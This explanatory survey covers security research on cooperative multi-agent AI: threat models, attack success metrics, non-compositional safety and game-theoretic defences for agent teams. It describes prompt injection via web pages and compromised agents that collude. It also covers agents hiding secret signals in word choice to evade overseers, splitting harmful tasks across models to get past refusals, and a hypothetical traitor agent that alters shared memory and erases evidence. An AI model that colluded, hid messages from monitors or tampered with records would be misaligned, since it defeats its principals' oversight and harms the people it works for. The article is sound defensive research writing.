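# Sound methods in security research on cooperative multi-agent AI

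## Cooperative agent teams, attackers and threat models

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that make their own decisions and interact to reach a shared goal. The agents may exchange messages, or they may affect one another only by acting in a shared environment. Security researchers study what an attacker can do by taking over an agent, deceiving it or tampering with messages between agents, and how designers can limit the damage.

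The wider field is called multi-agent security. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a research agenda by Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), defines it as the study of security challenges in networks of AI agents, starting with threats that arise or grow because the agents interact. The definition also includes defences and detection, the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination, the design of secure protocols and environments, and the points where agents interact with people and institutions. It covers rivals and strangers as well as teammates, so cooperative teams are only one part of the field.

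### Two kinds of team

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents together by trial and error. Each agent has a policy, usually a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. A training program adjusts the policies so that the team as a whole earns more reward. For example, a dozen warehouse robots might carry shelves to packing stations and be rewarded for the number of orders that leave on time. The robots learn to give way in narrow aisles because jams reduce the reward, without anyone writing a rule for it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that automated warehouses are one of the few places where multi-agent systems already work, under tight control. Researchers often study agent teams in simulators instead. In the fourth Cyber Autonomy Gym (CAGE) Challenge, an exercise in automated network defence, each agent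 guards one zone of a simulated computer network and has to coordinate with the others.

The other kind of team consists of language-model agents that exchange messages and use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to arrange a business trip. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a typical way of organising the work. A manager agent picks a subtask, such as finding a hotel near the client, and sends it to a group of agents with the right role. Each agent answers independently. The manager combines the answers using an aggregation rule, which might select one of them or ask a language model to summarise them all, and then decides whether another subtask is needed. If not, it assembles the results into a final answer.

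Teams whose agents choose from a fixed list of actions fail in different ways from teams of language-model agents. An attacker who controls a warehouse robot with a fixed list of actions can make it block an aisle but cannot use it to persuade other robots to do anything. Language-model agents communicate in free text, which, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe, blurs the line between data and instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a hotel's web page, to make the agent act against the wishes of the person it works for.

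### One principal or several

That person or organisation is the agent's principal. In the simplest case, a single company runs the whole travel team and can inspect every agent, cut its permissions or switch it off. If the hotel agent belongs to a booking platform and the visa agent to a law firm, everybody may still want the trip to happen, but no one can inspect all the agents.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish two failures, roughly by whether the agents share a goal. Agents that share a goal can still miscoordinate, for instance by following incompatible strategies. Agents with different goals can come into conflict, and making each one perfectly faithful to its own principal does not help if the principals' interests diverge. When different parties administer the agents, one dishonest party may also control several at once, a possibility that Wang and colleagues include in their attacker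 model. Treating each compromise as independent then understates the danger.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, know and can do, and what the defence must protect. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, explains that a security claim needs a threat model to be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could contradict it. Without a specified attacker, the claim "this defence is secure" is either impossible to contradict or trivially easy to contradict, since one can always imagine a strong enough attacker. A threat setting is the threat model together with the system, task and environment in which researchers study it.

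Wang and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack is untargeted if any wrong final answer will do, and targeted if the team has to return the particular answer the attacker chose. Steering the business trip booking to one overpriced hotel is a targeted attack, which is usually harder than an untargeted attack that only has to spoil the trip. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) instead uses the traditional information security categories of extracting private data, altering behaviour and disrupting operation. *Bounded Agents* (2026) takes the defender's side and lists what is worth protecting in an ordinary company: confidential data, tools, cloud resources, outgoing channels such as email, irreversible actions such as transfers and deletions, and the audit trail.

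Researchers commonly grade an attacker's knowledge by its access to the system. A white-box attacker sees the system's internals, and a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. The survey adds a grey-box attacker, who knows the architecture but not the model's weights (the numbers set by training). One such label is too coarse for a team. Wang and colleagues give their attacker white-box access to the agents it controls, then vary whether it sees the honest agents' answers, knows the aggregation rule, and knows which language model the manager runs on. They concede that seeing every honest answer may be rare in practice, but they study the case because it puts an upper bound on the threat.

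*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defends white-box testing on similar grounds, arguing that it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. A defence that truly withstands a better-informed attacker also withstands a worse-informed one with the same powers, but one that fails against the better-informed attacker might still hold up against anyone it is likely to meet.

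Threat models also differ in where the attacker is positioned and what it can do from there. The attacker may be an outsider who plants text on a web page, a user with limited rights, or a supplier who tampers with a model or tool before the team uses it. Much of the research concerns a compromised agent, a team member whose behaviour or messages the attacker wholly or partly controls. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) carefully defines what such an agent can see and do. The agent sees the identities and advertised skills of the others, the user's original task and any intermediate results that reach it. It can send any message, ignore a task or stall, but it cannot forge messages from other agents or read traffic between them.

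*ACIArena* (2026), a test suite for attacks that spread through a team, also allows an attacker to replace a message in transit between agents. Whether an attacker alters messages in transit or compromises an agent determines which defences make sense. Digital signatures can expose a message altered in transit, but they don't help against a compromised agent that signs false messages.

A good threat model also lists its exclusions, so that readers know what the results do not cover. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) studies a legitimate participant with ordinary privileges and excludes stolen credentials, compromised machines, supply-chain attacks and collusion, among other things. The exclusion of collusion matters most for teams, because Wang and colleagues allow collusion, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues note that cybersecurity normally assumes the worst case, in which all compromised machines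 act as one adversary.

An attacker's budget covers how many agents it can compromise, how many attempts it gets, how long it can keep going and how much computing power it can use. The number of compromised agents often decides whether an attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues expect honest answers to resemble one another, so their proposed defence picks the answer that agrees best with a large enough share of the others. A group of five agents keeps an honest majority only if no more than two are compromised.

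The order of play is the part of a threat model that is easiest to leave out. It matters because the side that moves last can respond to what the other has done. A static attack is fixed before its designer knows the defence, while an adaptive attack is designed and refined against the particular defence under test. Game theorists' standard model of this situation is the Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker then chooses the best response to it. Real attackers often have the advantage of moving last, since a company deploys its defence and leaves it running. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) explicitly assumes a black-box attacker who does not adapt, and leaves adaptive attacks to future work. Its results therefore cover only static attacks, which is a limitation because, according to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, heuristic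 defences against prompt injection remain vulnerable to adaptive ones.

### Measuring attack and defence

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Its meaning depends on the whole threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns that success rates are not comparable across threat models or objectives. For example, a 30% success rate at causing any booking error describes a very different weakness from a 30% success rate at causing one specific booking chosen by the attacker.

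The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1% and n = 100, that is about 63%. A defence that limits the success rate to 1% per attempt may therefore be adequate against an attacker who gets one chance but nearly useless against one who can keep trying.

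A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking too much. A filter that blocks every message stops every attack that travels by message, but it also stops all the team's work. A fair test therefore also reports the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate messages or actions that the defence wrongly blocks or flags. Even at a rate of 1%, a team that exchanges 2,000 legitimate messages a day would lose 20 of them.

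Measuring the loss of task performance under a defence reveals damage that a count of blocked messages would miss. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report an example from ChatDev, a team of language-model agents that writes software. The defence reworded every message to destroy any secret signal hidden in the choice of words. The team fully succeeded at 15 of 50 game-programming attempts without the defence, 4 with simple rewording, and 3 with rewording that took account of context. Some hidden channels survived the rewording. Fifty attempts is a small sample, but a fall from 15 to 3 or 4 is unlikely to be due to chance.

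### Why safe members can form an unsafe team

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents certified separately cannot be assumed safe together, because security in multi-agent systems is non-compositional: "Individually safe agents can compose into unsafe ..." The travel team is a simple example.

- The profile agent can read passport details but cannot send anything outside the company.
- The booking agent can write to any hotel but cannot read passport details.
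- Together they can send an employee's passport details to a stranger.

Two agents can be unsafe together even when testing each one alone would find no fault. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalizes this as a theorem. Let u₁ and u₂ be two capabilities and f a forbidden outcome, and suppose the only rule is that u₁ and u₂ jointly produce f. Let cl(A) be the set of everything reachable from a set of capabilities A, and call A safe if cl(A) does not contain f. Then {u₁} and {u₂} are both safe, because cl({u₁}) = {u₁} and cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, but their union is unsafe, because cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

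The proof is very short. Spera, the sole author, is a company researcher with a provisional patent on the methods, and acknowledges that security researchers have studied for decades how combining capabilities can lead to a gain of privileges. The theorem shows that safe parts do not always make a safe whole, but not how often real teams go wrong. Spera finds that 42.6% of sampled tool-using task records contain a step that needs several capabilities at once, but such steps are usually harmless, as when booking a flight.

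Teams can still be checked despite the theorem. Given a complete list of capabilities, rules and forbidden outcomes, a short algorithm computes what the combined team can reach, in time that grows linearly with the size of the list. But agents that write and run their own programs do not come with a complete list. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no algorithm can decide, for every such agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. They too conclude that agents proven safe alone can be unsafe in a group. Their result concerns agents in general, so a designer who restricts what a particular agent may run may still be able to prove something about it.

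In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) had an adversary split harmful tasks between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that does not. For one task, producing vulnerable code, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report a success rate of 43% for the pair and under 3% for either model alone. The experiment shows that testing models one at a time can miss most of a risk. It does not measure how easily an attacker could compromise a company's own agents, because the adversary assembled the team instead of breaking into an existing one.

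Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that harmful coordination may be indistinguishable from harmless conversation even to an overseer who reads every message. They point to known methods for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, but leave the formal treatment of undetectable threats to later work. The weaker claim, that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe team, does not depend on the stronger one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also allow that a team might be more robust than any single agent if its members can cover for one another's failures.

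### Three questions of method

If the security of a team cannot be inferred from its members, researchers have to study the team itself and choose a threat setting. Each setting combines choices of goal, knowledge, access, actions, budget and order of play, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want research to anticipate attacks that multi-agent systems make possible but that few people have yet observed. Researchers still disagree about how closely a setting must resemble real use.

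Theory can provide guarantees, which are proofs that a property holds against every attacker within stated assumptions, something no finite number of tests can show. But a guarantee covers a real system only if its assumptions hold for that system. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that classical proofs rest on a precise security assumption, such as a component that the attacker cannot tamper with or a mathematical problem that nobody can solve fast enough, and that it is unclear what the assumption could be for AI agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes treating the model itself as untrusted and enforcing the rules in the system around it, so that the guarantee would depend on assumptions about ordinary software.

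Many tests use an invented scenario, which the researchers wrote themselves and did not model on a deployed system or an observed attack. A successful attack shows that the weakness exists in that scenario, but a failed attack shows less, since a better attacker might have succeeded. It takes separate evidence to establish whether either result applies to a working system, and Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.

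## Arguments about which threat settings to study

Researchers need reasons for choosing one threat setting over another. Work on image classifiers, programs that give pictures labels such as "cat" or "stop sign", has produced a detailed argument about what counts as a good reason. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong label by changing the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. Dozens of papers have proposed defences against such changes, many in the name of security. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that these papers mostly studied toy games unrelated to any particular security concern.

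### Toy games and motivating examples

Gilmer and colleagues use "adversarial example" to mean an input that an attacker designs to make a model err. The attacker may submit any input under this definition, but well over fifty defence papers adopted much narrower rules. Under those rules, the attacker receives a randomly drawn picture x with correct label y and may add only a change δ whose size, ‖δ‖, is at most a small number ε. The attacker looks for the δ within that limit that makes the model's error largest.

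Gilmer and colleagues found no real product or service whose attackers would have to follow such rules. Perhaps the most common example in the papers was a subtly altered stop sign that self-driving cars misread. But an attacker could simply cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

They organise a threat model around four questions:

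- What is the attacker's goal, and does reaching it require fooling the model at all?
- What does the attacker know, and how often can they query the system?
- Which inputs can the attacker submit, and do they choose the starting point or receive one?
- Who moves first, and do the two sides play repeatedly?

A defender who acts after the attacker can collect samples of a static attack and train on them. Many papers on detecting adversarial examples did not say who acted first, and their detectors failed once other researchers designed inputs to evade them.

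The question about inputs leads to five classes, which differ in what the attacker has to preserve.

| Class of input | What the attacker may submit | Real example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody can notice | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed from a screen |
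| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to get past both a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues demand at least one sufficiently motivating example for each set of rules that researchers study for security reasons. They could not offer one for indistinguishable changes, the class closest to the rules in the defence papers. They cite a spam filter as a model of good practice. Its designers had noticed that spammers were deliberately misspelling telltale words, and built the filter to handle this.

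Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that were not limited to small changes. The leading defence for handwritten digits had survived many small-change attacks, but it was 0% robust when they altered the background of each picture by as much as they liked and left the digit readable. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the picture at a random angle, needed a median of six tries to fool the model and no knowledge of how it worked. These results show that a defence can be robust under one set of rules but not under another that is easier to justify. They do not show how a deployed filter would perform, because handwritten digits are only a stand-in for the content it would have to catch.

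A single motivating example is easy to supply, because an author can invent a story for almost any set of rules, and Gilmer and colleagues describe their own scenarios as sketches. The requirement becomes stricter if the author must also answer the question they raise about the stop sign attack, which is whether an attacker with this goal would choose this method over an easier one.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, partly dissented, noting that research on small changes can reveal basic facts about neural networks that may later matter for security. He and two colleagues had originally intended such changes as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would generalise. By 2018 the best solutions amounted to optimising the test measure directly, and they did not seem to carry over to other threat models. The objection is to presenting the solution to a toy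 problem as a security improvement, since work on toy problems can still be good basic research.

### From pictures to purchasing agents

Suppose a company buys its supplies through three language-model agents. A planner decides what to order, a web reader collects offers from suppliers' pages, and a payer transfers the money.

All four questions apply to this team, and the one about goals becomes more important. Gilmer and colleagues treat an attack on a classifier as successful when the classifier gives the wrong label. A thief who attacks the purchasing team wants money, so a test should count payments to the wrong account. If the web reader repeats a false bank account number and the payer rejects it, the attack has failed.

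The classes of input also carry over, with one adjustment. An attacker has to keep a supplier's page looking genuine if human buyers look at it too, but can write anything if only the web reader visits. A message from a compromised agent may be checked by another agent or a monitoring program, in which case it has to pass that reader's checks rather than look genuine to a person.

Limiting the attacker to small changes to a given input is a poor fit for language-model agents, since the attacker usually writes the text from scratch. The limit makes more sense for trained teams such as warehouse robots, whose sensors produce numbers that an attacker could shift slightly. Researchers who study that setting should still give an example of an attacker who can alter the readings a little but not a lot.

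Classifiers also judge each input separately, whereas a team of agents keeps information from earlier inputs. A false statement that the planner stores on Monday can affect an order on Friday, and an attacker can spread an attack over several messages that each look harmless. An attack success rate for single messages would not capture either kind of attack.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. The equivalent here is a dishonest supplier who posts overpriced offers until the planner accepts one by mistake. Many of the defences they reviewed made classifiers less accurate on ordinary pictures, which helps this attacker. A defence that makes the planner worse at its ordinary work would likewise help the dishonest supplier.

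### What attackers are known to do

The best-known evidence on real attackers comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). Many academic attacks use a model's internals to compute a gradient, the direction in which changing an input increases the model's error fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues, who include researchers at security and technology companies, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that involved computing a gradient.

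They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, human experts had to sort about 9,000 samples that the detector could not classify with confidence. Most of the phishing pages that the researchers examined were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A few of the others used simple, decades-old tricks.

This is good evidence that simple methods work but weaker evidence that attackers don't use sophisticated ones. A page that fooled the detector completely would have been confidently labelled harmless, so it would not have been among the uncertain samples. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

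Their second case study concerns Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and mixes machine learning with simpler techniques. The upper layers stop attacks that depend on many attempts, and few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. A spammer gets no immediate answer and may not know which layer blocked a post. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise point out that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are part of larger pipelines.

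The third case study shows that the effort an attack takes is hard to measure. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal with little time might prefer the third-place team's method.

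Academic papers rarely measure cost in this way. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning among 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should include the costs of both attack and defence, and that a defence that stops only poorly informed attackers has value because such attackers are more common.

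Several later works agree, though not all of them add evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that nobody has documented a real attacker using gradients. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) warns that a decade of work on adversarial examples has yet to show much practical benefit, and that the same could happen with research on language models. It also acknowledges that the risk may grow as vision models gain more direct control over physical systems.

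*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) does contribute new experience, from testers who attack products to find their weaknesses. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones and sometimes better, and the most effective attacks tended to combine several weaknesses in the surrounding system. The tested products resemble the purchasing team more than a phishing detector does, but testers do not have to make a profit, so their choices are only a rough guide to what a thief would do.

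### Threats that few people have observed

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call their focus on such threats an anticipatory posture. Their main argument for it is that designers are still deciding how agents will communicate and share information, so research can influence those decisions now but later could only help repair the results.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also suggest traits that a threat model for agents should describe. An attacker's position in the agent network determines which agents it can influence, and its reach is how far that influence spreads. The two can differ. For example, a compromised payer may empty the account without influencing any other agent. A compromised web reader handles no money, but it supplies most of the planner's price information.

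Compromised agents may also collude, and a colluding group may grow by attacking other agents or persuading them to go along with its aims. Two compromised agents in a group of five can end the honest majority by winning over one more. Researchers who specify the number of compromised agents in a threat model should therefore state whether that number can rise during the attack.

Other traits include access to shared memory, control over the agents' goals, and how far an agent acts without human direction. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also distinguish harmful behaviour that a person ordered from harmful behaviour that emerged in training. The damage may look the same, but the first calls for stricter user permissions and the second for changes to the training. They suggest these traits without measuring how often each occurs, so the list is more useful for describing a threat setting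 than for choosing one.

The argument for anticipating threats is strong against anyone who would wait for incidents. A new kind of system has no history of attacks, and the lack of one is little evidence that it is safe. Gilmer and colleagues accept work on hypothetical future threats rather than asking researchers to wait, but they favour situations based on real ones.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a change in ordinary cybersecurity as precedent. Defenders used to concentrate on removing malicious software after it appeared, but moved towards systems that forbid everything not expressly allowed, give each component only the access it needs, and trust no request merely because it comes from inside. These measures work without a forecast of the particular attack. The precedent therefore supports restricting agents early, but it is less useful for deciding which unobserved attack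 deserves years of detailed study. Research on small changes to pictures also addressed a threat that few people had seen, and by 2018 its main setting still had no convincing example.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher known for breaking published defences, suggests a way to anticipate attacks while keeping threat models realistic. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, a talk he gave while at Google, he judges attack papers by whether they have new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. He asks researchers to look for assumptions that are true in practice but that few have studied. One such assumption could be that several agents share a memory store. A researcher can check whether products have such a store, even if nobody has yet attacked one, but has no comparable way to check an assumption that attackers have arbitrary powers.

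### Assuming the worst

The argument for white-box testing also serves as a defence of unrealistic attackers in general, since whatever withstands a strong attacker should withstand a weaker one. Let L(D, a) be the harm that attack a causes under defence D. Let W be the set of attacks open to a weak attacker and S the set open to a strong one. If S contains everything in W, then

max over a in W of L(D, a) ≤ max over a in S of L(D, a).

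A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so a defence cannot hold up better against the stronger attacker. Gilmer and colleagues use this fact to check experiments. If a defence appears to hold up better against a white-box attacker than against a black-box one, the researchers have probably used a poor white-box attack.

However, the inequality concerns the worst attack that exists, and an experiment measures only the worst attack the researchers found. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than first reported. If a supposedly all-powerful attacker rarely succeeds, the researchers may just not have used its powers well, in which case the result gives no assurance about weaker attackers either.

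The reasoning also fails if W allows something that S does not. The digit defence resisted white-box attackers who knew everything about the model but could make only small changes to the picture. It failed when an attacker who knew nothing about the model drew a line across the picture. More knowledge does not make up for fewer permitted actions, so neither kind of attacker was simply stronger.

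Proofs of robustness face the same difficulty. A certificate of robustness typically guarantees that no change below a given size will alter a classifier's answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on such certificates, argues that the existing literature does not support using them in practice, and calls for research that starts from applications.

Even a correct worst-case analysis is not enough to choose a defence, because the choice also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share q of all cases are attacked, and a defence prevents b errors per attacked case but causes c extra errors per ordinary case. It reduces total errors only if qb > (1 − q)c, which means q > c/(b + c). If it prevents 19 errors per 100 attacked cases and causes one per 100 ordinary cases, more than 5% of cases must be attacked for it to reduce total errors.

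Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison of this kind, by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. One defended classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed type were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another was never the best choice, however often those attackers were present. The calculation has weaknesses, since it counts all errors as equally bad and treats the frequency of attackers as fixed, although attackers tend to go where the defence is poor. But it makes explicit how often the worst case is assumed to occur, which worst-case analysis leaves unstated.

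### What funders ask for

Funders also have to choose which settings to pay for. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation involving advanced AI, acknowledged in its earlier guidance that nobody can know which work will matter for systems that do not exist yet. It gave two warning signs: research that depends heavily on properties of existing systems that are likely to change in later generations, and theory with assumptions so restrictive that its results are unlikely to generalise.

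In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation issued a joint funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, offering grants of up to $1 million. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, as the call is titled, concentrates on agents that belong to different principals, though it acknowledges that most teams of agents today work for a single principal.

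The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* sets a stricter standard for realism than the earlier guidance. It excludes toy systems, meaning proposals that do not engage with agents built on the most advanced models under realistic deployment conditions. Classical games with a fixed set of moves qualify only with a credible plan for extending the results to agents that use language, tools and lasting memory. It also excludes proposals that simply reuse old mechanisms for identity, reputation or trust. A reputation system designed for people, for example, would have to work for agents that can copy themselves, lack a lasting biological identity and interact at machine speed.

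The two sets of criteria favor different studies. A study of frontier agents in realistic conditions satisfies the joint call, but its results may depend on the quirks of models that their makers will soon replace. An abstract model will not go out of date in the same way, though it may never have described any real system. The joint call is also partly anticipatory, because it requires realistic agents but places them in a setting with many principals, which is only beginning to appear.

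A researcher can reduce the conflict by asking which features of today's systems are likely to last. A model that obeys a certain phrase on a web page may stop doing so in its next release. Agents will probably keep reading text that strangers wrote, and software will remain easy to copy. An experiment can use current models to study a lasting feature, and repeating it on several models would show how much of the result is specific to one model.

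A study of the purchasing team would do badly under the joint call because the team works for a single company. The call excludes solutions that rely on a single principal, as well as defences of individual agents against malicious web content. The funders want to avoid work that companies or other programmes will do anyway, so the exclusions don't imply that the problem is unimportant. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security*, which describes one of its funding areas, does invite research on how well cooperation survives a small number of malicious agents or the corruption of key data. Criteria like these show where funders see gaps, but not what attackers will do.

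### One purchasing team, two attackers

The choice of setting matters in practice because different attackers call for different defences. The first example is a fraudster who can edit one supplier's page and wants a single payment to an account they control. They cannot see inside the team and learn only whether the money arrives. They can write anything that the supplier's staff and customers will not notice. The company chooses its defence before the attacks begin, and the fraudster then has 100 attempts, adjusting the page after each failure.

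The company might begin with a filter that looks for suspicious text. To keep the fraudster's overall chance of success below 5% across 100 independent attempts, the filter would have to hold the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%, or one in 1,950. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 5,800 test attempts with no successes. The filter would actually have to do even better, because the fraudster learns from each failure and the attempts are not independent.

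It is easier to change what the fraudster can gain. The company can keep a list of approved bank accounts, check each one by telephone when it first registers a supplier, and let the payer send money only to those accounts. Editing a web page would then not change where the money goes. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) supports this approach. It finds that making attacks harder improves robustness only if the easy routes are closed off, and recommends relying on signals that would take more resources to fake than attackers realistically have.

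The list also makes failed attempts visible, because the account on the page does not match the approved one. If the company suspends a supplier after three mismatches, the fraudster gets three attempts instead of 100. At a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 63% to 3%. However, honest suppliers who change banks face some delay. The list does not stop a dishonest supplier from overcharging, so the company also needs price limits and competing offers.

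Suppose instead that the attacker is an invented traitor who controls the web reader and can read and change every agent's memory. Because the traitor knows which payments a human will check, can alter the planner's record of who made the best offer, and can erase the evidence afterwards, it may need only one attempt to achieve the same goal.

| Defence | Against the fraudster | Against the traitor |
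|---|---|---|
| Filter for text on web pages | Lowers the chance per attempt | No effect, because the traitor changes memory directly |
| Suspension after three mismatches | Cuts 100 attempts to three | Little effect if one attempt is enough |
| Separate memory for each agent | No effect, because false details travel in normal messages | Removes access to the other agents' memories |
| Log that agents cannot edit | Helps investigators afterwards | Stops the traitor from erasing the evidence |
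| Approved accounts stored outside the agents' reach | Blocks the payment | Blocks the payment |

A company that studied only the traitor might spend its budget on separating the agents' memories and do nothing to stop the fraudster. One that studied only the fraudster might store the list of approved accounts in the payer's memory, where a traitor could rewrite it. Keeping the list in separate software that no agent can change works in both settings, so there is good reason to do it first. But the traitor could still leak confidential prices or order goods that nobody needs.

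This traitor is strictly stronger than the fraudster, because a compromised web reader can report any page, including whatever the fraudster would have written. A traitor that controlled the payer and could read the other agents' memories but not change them would not be strictly stronger. It would know far more than the fraudster but could not show the planner a false offer, so a team that withstood it could still be fooled by an edited web page.

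Whether the traitor deserves study depends on how companies build such teams. If all three agents share one memory store that each can edit, anyone who takes over the web reader also gains the traitor's powers, and a product built that way would be the motivating example that Gilmer and colleagues ask for. If each agent has its own protected memory, an attacker who can change all of them has probably taken over the machines that run the team. The company would then do better to secure its servers, since an attacker with that much control might not need the agents to take the money. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) makes a similar point about attacks on classifiers, arguing that some assumed powers, if attackers really had them, would reveal a more serious security problem elsewhere in the system.

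## Defences derived from game theory

Once researchers have fixed a threat setting, they can derive a defence from it. They write the team's task as a mathematical decision problem, add the attacker's options, and calculate which behaviour leaves the team best off. To do this they must write down their assumptions, which a reader can then compare with a real system.

### The team's problem and the attacker's

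The usual starting point is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, a model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, build their defence on it. A Dec-POMDP specifies:

- the agents, numbered 1 to N
- the possible states s of the environment, such as the positions of all robots and shelves in a warehouse
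- what each agent can observe in each state
- the actions open to each agent
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the state changes from s to s′ when the agents take the joint action a
- a reward R(s, a) that the whole team shares
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Agent i knows only its own history Hᵢ of observations and actions. Its policy πᵢ turns that history into a probability for each action. The team wants the joint policy π that maximises the expected total reward,

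J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

To add an attacker, Li and colleagues give each agent a hidden type θᵢ, which is 0 if the agent is honest and 1 if it is compromised. The attacker's policy π̂ chooses the actions of any compromised agent, so the reward now depends on both policies. The team's max-min objective is

max over π of min over π̂ of J(π, π̂).

For each policy the team might adopt, the designer finds the attack that leaves the team with the lowest expected reward, then picks the policy for which this lowest reward is highest. No attack in the model can push the team's expected reward below that value. The order of the two steps matches the order of play, in which the team commits to a policy before the attacker responds.

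Li and colleagues prove that a most harmful attacker exists for any fixed team policy. Because the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the team as part of the environment and faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Researchers use the same idea to build adaptive attacks, by training an attacker against a team that has finished training.

The best defence can depend on what the attacker sees. Suppose an honest robot has to pass through either the left or the right aisle, and a compromised robot can block one of them. If the compromised robot sees which aisle the honest robot has chosen before blocking one, it always blocks that aisle, and choosing at random gains nothing. If it has to act without seeing the choice, a coin toss gets the honest robot through half the time, while always choosing the same aisle never works against an attacker who knows the policy.

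*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves that a team can do as well with a policy that never randomises as with any other if the attacker sees each planned joint action, but that randomising can be essential if the attacker does not. The team has a single planner that chooses every agent's actions, so the result does not cover the difficulty of coordinating agents that see different things.

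### Beliefs about who is compromised

Some earlier methods trained each agent as if all its teammates were adversaries. This gives agents little reason to rely on one another and can make the team too cautious. Li and colleagues instead treat the problem as a Bayesian game, in which each player has a hidden type and acts on the probabilities it assigns to the other players' types.

They distinguish two ways of using those probabilities. An *ex ante* policy relies on the prior p(θ), the probabilities before play begins. An *ex interim* policy relies on the belief p(θ | H), which each agent updates from its own history. If V_θ(s) is the expected reward from state s when the types are θ, the two objectives are

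*ex ante*: max over π of E_p(θ)[ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ]

*ex interim*: max over π of E_p(θ | H)[ min over π̂ of V_θ(s) ].

Both still assume that a compromised agent does its worst. They differ in how much the team can learn about which agent that is.

Suppose a robot has a 10% prior chance of being compromised. Honest robots stop in an aisle on 5% of trips, and compromised ones on 50%. A compromised robot is ten times as likely to stop, so by Bayes' rule, observing one stop raises the odds that the robot is compromised from 1:9 to 10:9, or about 53%. A second stop on another trip raises the probability to about 92%. An *ex interim* teammate would start to avoid that robot but keep cooperating with the others.

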